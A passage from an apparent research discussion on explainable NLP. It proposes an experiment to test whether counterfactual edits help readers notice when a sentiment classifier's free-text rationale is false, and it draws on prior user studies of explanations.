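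This reply appears untested. Hase and Bansal's Composite contained counterfactual edits but no free-text rationale. Neither Hong and Roth nor Pafla and colleagues gave readers counterfactuals. The InterroLang study offered all three kinds of explanation but did not plant false rationales.

The *Polyjuice* study gives some reason for doubt. Its participants saw how the model responded to their own edits, yet they often drew the wrong conclusions. The benefit would also depend heavily on which edit the reader saw. If the classifier relied on both the adjectives and the rating, a program might change "dull" to "gripping" and get a positive label. That counterfactual would be valid, but it would make the explanation about boredom more convincing without revealing that the rating also mattered.

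A direct test could use a classifier trained to follow the rating, so researchers would know that the rationale about boredom was false. Separate groups would see no explanation, the rationale, the counterfactual, both, or a rationale as long as both together. Everyone would then predict the label of a review that praises a film but ends with "2/10". Readers who believed the rationale would answer "positive", but the classifier would answer "negative". The researchers would also need a second classifier for which the rationale was true, to check that the counterfactual didn't make people reject true rationales too.

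Wu and colleagues' selection method could supply the edits for such a test. It picks cases in which a saliency map leads to the wrong expectation, and a similar program could find cases in which the rationale does. A language model would read the rationale, predict the classifier's label for many edited reviews, and keep those it predicted wrongly. Readers would then see the edits most likely to expose a false rationale, instead of the smallest ones.
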